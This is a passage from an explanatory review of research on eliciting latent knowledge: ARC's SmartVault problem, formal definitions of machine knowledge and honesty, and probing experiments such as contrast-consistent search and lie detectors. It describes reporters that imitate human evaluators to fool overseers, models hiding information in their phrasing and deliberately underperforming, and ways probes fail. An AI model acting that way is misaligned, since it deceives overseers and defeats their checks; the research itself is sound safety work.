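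Christiano and colleagues say the seven criteria are not necessary conditions, so a model that fails some of them may still know. They say the criteria are not quite sufficient either, because they can imagine a case that meets all seven in which, intuitively, the model didn't really know. They also say they don't know how to test whether an arbitrary case meets the criteria. The report therefore doesn't define knowledge by a measurement, and the later probing experiments had to supply their own measurements.

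### Why the report leaves the word undefined

The report doesn't formally define knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect to be able to until they have solved the problem. Until then they rely on human judgement about what a model knows, which they admit is unsatisfying. They argue that the lack of a definition isn't slowing research, because every training method they considered has counterexamples in which the model clearly knew better. Finding a method whose only failures are debatable would already be significant progress. They also leave "honesty" undefined, because they think it is hard to say what a solution should look like before there is a concrete situation that needs one.

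The prize contest gives this defence some support, because the Alignment Research Center's objections to popular proposals didn't depend on what counts as knowing. It rejected the proposals because a bad reporter could cheat, for example by hiding information in the phrasing of its answers.

It is easy to judge what the predictor knows in a thought experiment, because whoever writes the story decides what it has worked out. When a real model gives a wrong answer, a researcher has to find out whether it had the right one, and nobody can tell that just by looking at its activations.

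Christiano and colleagues don't need the word "knows" when they specify a case precisely. They imagine people who live in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. These people can see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think about the world as objects that move around, while the predictor reasons about individual cells.

If someone asks how likely it is that an object is in a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities that the predictor gives to all the possible histories of the grid in which the matching pattern of cells is there. If those probabilities are badly wrong, the answer will be wrong too, but the direct translator will have worked as intended, because it reports how strongly the predictor believes that the object is there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes this explicit in its formal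 version of ELK, where the goal is a capable system that honestly reports its beliefs.

### When the predictor is wrong

One training method in the report shows the difference between knowledge and belief. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened, so training includes thefts that the watchers would have missed. Christiano and colleagues mention in passing that the operator will sometimes fool the AI as well. The direct translator will then answer that the diamond is safe, and training will penalise it for being wrong.

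The predictor doesn't know that the diamond is safe, because it isn't, but the direct translator is still supposed to report the predictor's view that it is. The reporter that ARC wants therefore passes on the predictor's view whether or not that view amounts to knowledge, which makes the reporter honest in Evans and colleagues' sense.

The report's test for failure uses "knows" in the strict sense. A training method fails if the reporter gives an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A sincere mistake doesn't count as a failure under this test. Neither does a dishonest answer that happens to be true, even though ARC's goal is honesty. Suppose the operator has stolen the diamond and fooled the predictor, but has left a clue that would make a person suspicious. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is gone. This contradicts the predictor's conclusion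 but is correct, so the breaker can't use it as a counterexample. Similarly, the model that takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia gives a dishonest but true answer when it says "Canberra".

In another example, the AI correctly attributes flu to viruses, while its human overseers wrongly blame miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer that miasma was present if that is the only way the overseers can explain such an outbreak, but that miasma was not the cause if a bioterrorist had poisoned the guests.

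Taken literally, "miasma was present" is false, and the AI doesn't believe it. The answer Christiano and colleagues want is a translation in which "miasma" stands for whatever really causes such outbreaks, so it is neither knowledge nor sincere belief in the usual sense. They accept that the boundaries here are fuzzy, and say they would never treat a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample.

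The roles could also be reversed, so that people know about viruses but the predictor reasons about bad air. It might predict outbreaks well because its "bad air" variable rises and falls with the virus. If it also understood what people mean by "virus", it might meet all seven criteria for knowing that the virus was present. The criteria require something in the model to track the fact, but they don't require the model to have the right theory about it.

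### Why the AI has to be right and people wrong

ARC avoids most of these difficulties by aiming for *narrow elicitation*. It wants answers only to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. If someone has kidnapped a man and replaced him with a double, the AI must not report that the man looks the same as yesterday because he is the same man. It doesn't have to explain how the kidnapper made the switch, which may involve technology that people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer, where "chance" covers everything people can't model, though a strict honesty standard might not allow that.

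Eliciting Latent Knowledge suggests that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If people can tell that they are alive and well, and that their sensors are working, they can leave it to their future selves to answer harder questions about what they want. Christiano made a similar argument in a talk that Gerlach announced on the Effective Altruism Forum. The abstract describes latent "knowledge", in quotation marks, as something a system builds up because it helps achieve a low loss. According to the abstract, eliciting this knowledge would be much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely, even if researchers could do it only where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

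The way the SmartVault chooses its plans explains why the agenda concentrates on cases where the AI is right and people are wrong. The SmartVault searches for sequences of actions whose predicted videos people will approve of. If fooling people is easier than protecting the diamond, the search may well find plans that fool them. A faked scene looks normal only because someone or something has arranged it to, and the predictor has to foresee the result. It is therefore likely to have the relevant facts in the cases where people have lost track of them.

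An honest reporter would make the most difference when the predictor is right and people are wrong, because that is the only case where people can learn the truth by asking. If both are fooled, the direct translator and the human simulator will give the same reassuring answer. Training can't make a reporter reveal something the predictor never worked out, so people would need better sensors or a better predictor. If people are right and the predictor is wrong, they don't need its answer. "Knowledge" is a natural word for what the predictor believes when it is right and people are wrong, since those beliefs are true, but the direct translator would report false beliefs in the same way.

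The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later looked for a method that would not require anyone to say what the model knows. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from November 2022, proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Researchers would start with situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and find an explanation of how the predictor arrives at that picture. They would then check whether the explanation still holds in a new situation. Normally the picture stays the same from one frame to the next because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but if a robber has swapped in a fake between frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

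This check could also raise a false alarm. If the SmartVault faces a robber for the first time and stops him with a clever new defence, the diamond stays on camera for an unusual reason, even though it is safe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and tracing both readings back to their common cause. That cause is the diamond's presence if the defence worked, but only the robber if he faked both readings. The method needs a definition of "explanation", and ARC did not yet have an adequate one.

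## Attempts to define a machine's knowledge formally

Christiano and colleagues left "knowledge" undefined. Other researchers have tried to write down a definition that would also apply outside thought experiments.

### A definition in physics

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) begins a series of essays on how to test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system, such as a sealed shipping container. The test must not assume that the region contains an agent with beliefs.

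Flint had a practical reason for this restriction. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum wants to find out whether it has built a sophisticated model of human psychology. Asking the robot is no use if it might lie. Offering it bets is not much better, because a deceptive system could lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent. The owner needs a test that examines the robot's internals and doesn't rely on anything it reports.

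The simplest candidate definition is that an object holds knowledge of something if it resembles that thing. A paper map on a sailing ship holds knowledge of the coast if its lines match the coastline, and knowledge accumulates as the match improves. But the navigator could store the same map as a computer file. The ones and zeros in the file look nothing like a coastline, so by this definition the computer would hold no knowledge of the coast.

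*Mutual information* does not depend on how someone stores the map. It measures how far the state of one thing narrows down the state of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. Suppose a computer with a camera searches the container for a box that is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Someone who knows nothing about the box needs three yes-or-no questions to locate it. Someone who can read the computer's memory after the search needs none, so the memory and the box share three bits of information. Measuring this shared information takes many runs with the box in different places, because a single run can't show that the memory would have been different if the box had been elsewhere.

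Mutual information is too broad a definition of knowledge because almost everything carries information about its surroundings. Light from the box hits the computer's case as well as its camera, and each photon may dislodge an electron or break a chemical bond. In principle, these marks reveal the box's location just as the computer's memory does, and a rock orbiting the Earth carries information about human affairs in the same way. The definition also fails for self-knowledge. Anything has perfect mutual information with itself, so a rock would already know itself completely, and a computer that mapped its own circuits with an electron microscope would learn nothing.

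One commenter accepted that the rock has knowledge, since anyone who examined it closely enough for long enough could learn about human affairs from it. Flint replied that videos of people stored in a robot vacuum would be less worrying than a model of their psychology, even if the videos contained all the data needed to build the model. Flint wanted to define information that is ready for use, and conceded that calling this "knowledge" might stretch the word.

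Mutual information also fails to distinguish being right from being reliably wrong, which matters more for honesty. A computer that always records the box at the opposite end of the container has the same three bits of mutual information with the box's location as a computer that records it correctly. If it acted on its records, it would go to the wrong end nearly every time. Most people would say it has a false belief about where the box is, and nobody would say it knows.

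Flint next tried counting only some of the information in a machine as knowledge. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but an engineer can group these arrangements into "one" and "zero" and predict what the computer will do next from the ones and zeros alone. A grouping with this property is a *digital abstraction layer*. Counting only information at this level excludes the marks on the computer's case and those on the rock.

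If knowledge is defined as mutual information with the world, a video recorder that keeps every frame has at least as much of it as a robot that works out a map from the same frames and then deletes them. A model M computed from data D alone can't contain more information about the world than D does, or I(world; M) ≤ I(world; D). On this definition, working something out never increases knowledge and often reduces it. That would make the definition useless for the SmartVault, where people and the predictor have access to the same footage and the predictor's advantage lies in what it works out.

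Another commenter proposed measuring how much a map shortens the description of a fact, K(x) − K(x | r). K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the fact x, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest one that does so given the map r. The commenter soon withdrew the idea because it accounts for a program's length but not its running time. A short program might recover a coastline from years of raw footage, but only after an enormous amount of computation.

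The last candidate is that knowledge is whatever leads to effective action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later essay in the series, turns this into a test that suddenly changes the machine's surroundings. A go-kart with a camera sees a right-hand bend ahead and prepares to turn right. At the last moment, an experimenter swaps in a left-hand bend. The go-kart takes the bend worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along. If swaps like this make its driving systematically worse, it had accumulated knowledge of the track. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally badly either way, so it had accumulated none. Adding a video recorder to the simpler go-kart doesn't change its driving, so the test still finds no knowledge and handles the case that defeated the previous definition.

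Flint also rejected this definition, using the example of a ship that sinks with its crew and the accurate map they have drawn of a coast. Nobody ever acts on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board, although a visitor could have watched the map improve. The definition would also fail the owner of the robot vacuum, who needs to learn about its model of human psychology before it acts on that model. Some readers found the counterexample less convincing. One pointed out that a visitor could just as well have retrieved the recordings from the go-kart. Another suggested that people count the lost map as knowledge only because they expect someone to be able to read maps, in which case a definition would have to include the likely readers.

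Another limitation of the kidnapping test is that it detects commitment to one picture of the world, whether or not that picture is accurate, which is much closer to belief than to knowledge. The essay's own example of a satellite tracker shows this. The tracker scans the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. As it settles on a position, its success depends more and more on the satellite being there. A tracker that has settled on the wrong position is just as committed, and would do just as badly if an experimenter moved the satellite somewhere new.

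Flint finished the series without a definition of knowledge. The candidates that left out how a machine uses its information classified far too much as knowledge, and the one that included use ended up measuring something like belief. These failures don't prove that a purely physical definition is impossible. But many philosophers explain belief by the way it guides action, so a successful definition based on use would probably define belief first.

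### Five philosophical definitions applied to language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had used "knowledge" somewhat haphazardly when writing about language models. They turned five philosophers' accounts of knowledge into conditions that a model could meet or fail.

Most of the conditions depend on a definition of belief. A model *believes* p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. What counts is not how likely the model is to produce the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", but how much more confident it is in Berlin than in Hamburg or Munich. Fierro and colleagues also define a stricter state called *belief+*. A model believes+ p if:

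- it believes p;
- it believes every q that follows logically from p;
- it does not believe any q that implies that p is false.

If a model's confidence obeyed the laws of probability and "high" meant more than 50%, the second and third conditions would add nothing, because whatever follows from p is at least as probable as p, and two statements that can't both be true can't both be more than 50% probable. The conditions matter because language models are often inconsistent. For example, a model may complete one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg".

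| Philosopher | A language model knows p if |
|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | p is true and the model believes+ p |
| Robert Nozick | p is true, the model believes p, and the model or its inference to p is partly interpretable, for instance because it can give a rationale |
| Linda Zagzebski | p is true, the model believes p, and the cause of its belief is "motivated only by truthfulness" |
| J. L. Austin | it probably meets Sartwell's condition for p, and also for the relevant statements that believing p leads it to believe |
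| Timothy Williamson | its "knowledge bank" includes p |

The definitions in every row except the last require high confidence. Under these four, a true answer in which the model has little confidence is not knowledge, however reliably the model produces it. Radford's quiz contestant, who thinks he is guessing, would fail all four. Fierro and colleagues don't say how high the confidence has to be. Their appendix uses the figure 0.95, but for how likely a model must be to believe what follows from its other beliefs. Their worked example uses the answers the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

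In the example, Fierro and colleagues consider whether Llama 3, an open model from Meta, knows that platypuses are mammals. The small version they tested answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model doesn't know that they are by Sartwell's condition. It does know by Nozick's condition, because when asked to explain step by step, it correctly described platypuses as monotremes, a group of mammals that lay eggs. It also knows by Austin's condition, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right in most cases.

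Sartwell's condition seems too strict here. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning only that mammals generally don't.

The knowledge-bank definition is the only one that leaves out belief, but it also leaves out truth. On the crudest reading, the whole model is the bank, and it knows whatever it outputs, including its mistakes. Fierro and colleagues recommend against this version because it makes knowledge indistinguishable from belief. On another reading, a separate component of the model would hold the things it knows, but they knew of no one who had found one. The definition is also an odd version of Williamson's view, since Williamson holds that knowledge requires truth and denies only that anyone can analyse it into belief plus other ingredients.

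Some researchers have avoided the word "knowledge" because they considered "belief" more cautious. Fierro and colleagues mention a group led by Peter Hase that chose to write about language models' beliefs. The group argued that if knowledge is justified true belief, it is harder to say that a model knows something than that it believes it.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents read a fictional story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated informal versions of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The knowledge-bank definition did worst, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 1 or 2. Zagzebski's did best among philosophers, 62% of whom chose 4 or 5, as did 57% of computer scientists. For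 Nozick's, 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists chose 4 or 5. The two groups disagreed about true belief, which 49% of philosophers rated 1 or 2 and 52% of computer scientists rated 4 or 5. Most philosophers also rejected Austin's definition, although it is the closest to how researchers test models in practice.

These ratings only weakly support the formal conditions. The respondents were judging statements about a human scientist, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their version of Austin's definition misled some people. Still, the most popular definition requires the most from a machine's mind. To apply Zagzebski's condition, a researcher has to establish that a model has a belief and then find out what motivated it. How to test for this is an open question. Suggestions include checking whether a model can tell reliable training data from unreliable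 data and looking for different internal mechanisms behind recalling a fact and guessing it.

The survey also included direct questions about language models. Among philosophers, 54% said that the models of the time had no knowledge and 11% said that they had some. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, accepted that a language model could know something in theory.

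### A formal model of belief

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a June 2026 paper by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, formalises belief but does not define knowledge. Since philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge, the researchers use the word in what they call a common-sense way. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, and say this does not commit them to the view that an AI system has a mind or is conscious.

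Their main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone may also ask it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make an informed guess, but the developers have no record of sunshine to check its answer against.

Friedl and colleagues represent this situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. Besides variables such as rainfall, the diagram includes the agent's decision (here, its answer) and the score that training tries to maximise. A variable is *observable* for anyone who sees it directly and *latent* for everyone else. They take "latent" in "eliciting latent knowledge" to mean latent for the people who ask the question. The AI system may also have to infer the fact, or it may have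 a sensor that shows it directly. On this reading, the word "latent" doesn't indicate whether the AI system is hiding anything.

The diagram comes in two versions. The *true model* contains the real causal structure and probabilities, and the *subjective model* contains them as the agent takes them to be. For a question about a variable Y, the definitions are:

- Truthful: the answer "y" is truthful if Y = y.
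- Honest: the answer "y" is honest if B(Y = y | o) ≥ B(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′, where B is the probability in the subjective model and o is what the agent observes.

Suppose the weather reporter's subjective model, given the day's measurements, assigns a 70% probability to sun and 30% to cloud. (These figures and the ones below are invented.) "Sunny" is then the honest answer, even if the day was cloudy. This is Evans and colleagues' distinction between honesty and truthfulness, with "believes" replaced by "considers most probable".

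The replacement matters because the most probable answer may not be very probable. If the subjective model gives sun 40%, cloud 35% and fog 25%, "sunny" is still the honest answer, even though the weather reporter thinks the sun probably wasn't shining. The answer alone doesn't show that uncertainty. Fierro and colleagues would hardly count 40% confidence as belief. An answer can therefore be honest under one formal definition even though, under another, the model doesn't believe it.

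### When honest answers are true

An honest agent can be wrong because its observations don't determine the answer, as when sunny days and cloudy days sometimes produce identical reports. It can also be wrong because it misinterprets its observations, for instance by mistakenly thinking the thermometer is broken. Theorem 4.1 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states that if neither problem occurs, the honest ways of answering are exactly the truthful ones.

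The theorem excludes inadequate observations by assuming that the agent is *in a position to correctly guess* Y. In the true model, every possible set of observations must make one value of Y more likely than any other, and that value must be almost certainly correct. The theorem excludes misinterpretation by assuming that the agent is sufficiently capable. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by *regret*, the expected score that the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Regret must be low however the environment shifts. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the weather reporter learns of this. A capable reporter whose score depends on the real weather will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

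The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent with low regret under all such shifts must have an accurate causal model. If regret is at most δ, the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ. When δ is smaller than 1/(2C), that probability is more than one half, so the right answer is the agent's best guess.

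The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one score that meet two conditions. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, because otherwise the agent could score well without learning anything about it. The agent's decision must also affect its score directly, without changing something else that the score depends on. Reporting the weather doesn't change the weather, so the example qualifies. An AI salesperson that earns points for sales does not qualify, because its statements change what customers do. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

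One step in the proof uses a formal notion of *knowability*. A variable is knowable if, in the true model, whatever the agent observes gives one value a probability of 1. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to being in a position to guess correctly. Knowability depends only on the true model, so it leaves out belief. It describes the evidence available to an agent, not what the agent has concluded from it. The sunshine may be knowable to a weather reporter that is convinced the day was cloudy. In this respect, knowability resembles Evans and colleagues' test for negligent falsehoods. Knowability can't replace belief in the definition of honesty, because it doesn't distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake.

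### Why correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty

In training, an evaluator, which could be a person or a program, gives the agent 1 point for an answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 for any other. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider true. It generalizes the human simulator in the SmartVault example.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make *learnable mistakes*. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the evaluator assumes that every warm day is sunny. On a warm day with heavy rain, the weather reporter considers cloud more likely but can earn the point only by answering "sunny". An agent is robustly capable if it achieves the best possible expected score under every shift. According to the theorem, if an evaluator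 makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The theorem assumes the same two conditions on the environment as before. Greater capability doesn't help, because it also makes the agent better at predicting the evaluator's mistakes. Random mistakes do less harm, since an agent that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result in the title, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation that training doesn't include. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Suppose every warm day in the training reports really was sunny, and the company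 then deploys the weather reporter in a country where warm days are often overcast. An honest weather reporter and an evaluation simulator would both have scored perfectly in training, but on a warm, overcast day in the new country, the honest reporter would answer "cloudy" and the simulator would answer "sunny".

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between agents it can't distinguish, and so could produce the bad one. The theorem shows that correct feedback on answers can't rule out an evaluation simulator, not that one is likely. It doesn't apply to methods that favor honest agents on other grounds, such as by examining their internal computations. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

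Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This removes the translation problem that ARC considered central. A weather reporter that reasoned about individual air molecules and had no variable for sunshine would fall outside the framework, as would the AI whose overseers ask it about miasma. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what an honest answer would be in such cases.

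The assumption makes the impossibility theorem more worrying, since correct feedback fails to guarantee honesty even without the translation problem. But it also makes the definition of honesty harder to apply, because the agent must have a probability for sunshine. In Theorem 4.1, an agent that succeeds under every possible shift must have probabilities close to the true ones. Developers can test only a few of those shifts, so for a real language model they would need another way to find out which outcome the model assigns the highest probability.

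## How experiments measure what a model knows

Experimenters get around this difficulty by using an *operational definition* of knowing, which means they choose something they can measure and stipulate which result counts as knowing. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing facts from training data to answers, divides these measurements into two groups. Some use only what a model writes, and others use its activations or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Studies of either kind rarely check what the model read in training, so a model may get credit for knowing something it guessed.

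### Quizzes and self-assessment

The oldest of these tests dates from 2019, when Fabio Petroni and colleagues asked whether language models could serve as knowledge bases, which are structured collections of facts that other programs can search. They gave a model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Australia is ___", and counted it as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. Researchers later asked direct questions instead, but they still counted a correct answer as knowledge.

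A single answer can be a poor guide to what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that the answer may change with the wording of the question or the procedure for choosing each word. A model that always writes the most likely next word can give a wrong answer even though it assigns a higher probability overall to a right one.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models assess themselves in two ways. To measure P(True), researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability that the next word is "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", they train the model to predict from the question alone how likely it is to answer correctly. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, models' estimates of their own correctness improved with scale.

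P(IK) measures knowledge by the standard of a quiz, because it predicts whether the model will answer correctly. P(True) is closer to a measure of belief. A model that had wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital could give "Sydney" a high P(True), and the score would accurately reflect the model's mistake.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a measure that needed neither the model's answers nor an answer key. They were looking for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge", and put quotation marks around both words. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear yes-no question can't have both answers. If something inside the model tracks the truth, it should switch when "Yes" becomes "No". The method has four steps:

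1. *Write contrast pairs.* For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻). One of them is true, but the method gets no information about which.
2. *Record the activations.* They feed both texts to the model and save its activations at the last word of each.
3. *Normalise.* The most obvious difference between the texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To hide it, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No".
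4. *Train a probe.* The probe turns the activations for a text into a number p between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training changes only the probe, and minimises the sum of two losses.

The losses for each question are:

- Consistency loss: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- Confidence loss: [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that gave every text 0.5 would have zero consistency loss. The confidence loss rules this out because it is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

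Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Giving both texts 0.5 would produce a total loss of 0.25. To get an answer, the researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and read anything above 0.5 as "Yes". The average here is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe with all its answers reversed fits about as well. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, so no CCS probe could score below 50%. This step used an answer key, although they describe a way to do without one.

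"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without an answer key, on six models. The ten sets of questions ranged from whether a film review was positive to common-sense reasoning. The averages exclude one model because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after a correction for bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with an answer key reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the available information.

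Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with a few wrongly answered questions, hoping the models would go on to answer wrongly too. Most of them didn't, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Of the results, this one best supports the idea that a model's knowledge is separate from its output, though it comes from a single model.

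### Features that pass the test without being knowledge

Neither loss is defined in terms of truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that many things other than truth satisfy both losses perfectly. They use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a model.

A probe can sort questions by any yes-no property, such as whether they have an even number of letters. It gives x⁺ a 1 and x⁻ a 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. The probe is therefore perfect by the standard of CCS, even though its answer to whether cats are mammals depends only on the number of letters in the question. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any probe and any such property,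 there is another probe with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions by that property.

The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues tried to get CCS to find one. They gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), prompts containing film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS had classified the original reviews well. With the extra words, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added.

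In a less artificial version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, the prompts described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong answer about texts on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, matched her wrong answers about companies while classifying texts on other topics well.

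Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, even with stricter consistency rules. A model that predicts internet text well probably represents what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. But their experiments don't quite show a probe reading a character's beliefs. They acknowledge in a footnote that the probe in the second experiment might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

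More recent work supports the general worry. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes tested failed on the resulting 8,916 answers.

### Probes and the word "not"

With an answer key, researchers can train the probe directly on truth, which might seem to solve the problem. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had done this with thousands of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, chemical elements and companies. To check that a probe had learned something general, they tested it on a subject left out of its training.

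In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA and tested them on negated versions of some of the statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the probes' accuracy across three layers of the model. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%.

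| Statements | Original | Negated | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would get only about 18% of the negated science statements right, because it would get a negated statement wrong whenever it had gotten the original right. These probes did better than that but worse than chance. Even after extra training that included the original version of every test statement and negated statements on the other subject, they did little better than chance.

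CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of statements and their negations. It achieved a very low loss, but its accuracy was 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. They gave affirmative statements average scores of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less, although normalisation was supposed to prevent this.

The negation failure can be partly fixed. *Truth is Universal*, which starts from Levinstein and Herrmann's result, presents a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann's broader argument is harder to answer. "True and widely believed" satisfies the consistency rule as well as "true" does, because the probability that a statement is true and widely believed and the probability that it is false or not widely believed also add up to 1.

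An answer key doesn't remove the ambiguity. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe could learn any of these properties and score well. For ELK this would be the worst kind of error, because a probe that reads "widely believed" gives the same answers as the human simulator. (The labels also affect whether "knowledge" here has to be true, which is a separate question.)

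Levinstein and Herrmann describe all these probes as attempts to measure beliefs, but they say an accurate probe might still not report the model's view. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts can be very accurate, but they are not what the uncle believes. Information in the activations counts as the model's own view only if the model itself uses it, which is also one of Christiano and colleagues' seven signs of knowledge.

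### Models trained to answer wrongly

In all these experiments, researchers had to guess what the model knew. To be more confident about this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained their own "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". In the addition questions, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 13 + 24 = 37 and accepts 13 + 24 = 47. They made 96 such models by training eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions.

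The researchers then trained probes on prompts mentioning Alice and applied them to prompts mentioning Bob. If the probes still pick out the correct answers, the model has what they call *context-independent knowledge*, which remains in its activations even when its output is wrong.

They measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They reported how far each probe got from a floor, the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's mistakes, to a ceiling, the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

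gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

An ordinary labelled probe applied to contrast pairs did best, recovering 89% of the gap. The harder test resembled the SmartVault problem, in which people can label only the easy cases. Probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions, which is possible because it needs no labels.

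This is good evidence that a model can keep a correct answer in its activations while it outputs a wrong one. The result depends on which layers researchers probe, though, because probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead of the correct answer.

It is less clear that the models were hiding anything. Several sets of questions are about what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a certain city is a state capital. If Bob makes mistakes, "yes" can be the right answer even when the city isn't the capital. The probe's result would then be about the city and the model's output about Bob, so neither would be false.

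### Ranking the possible answers

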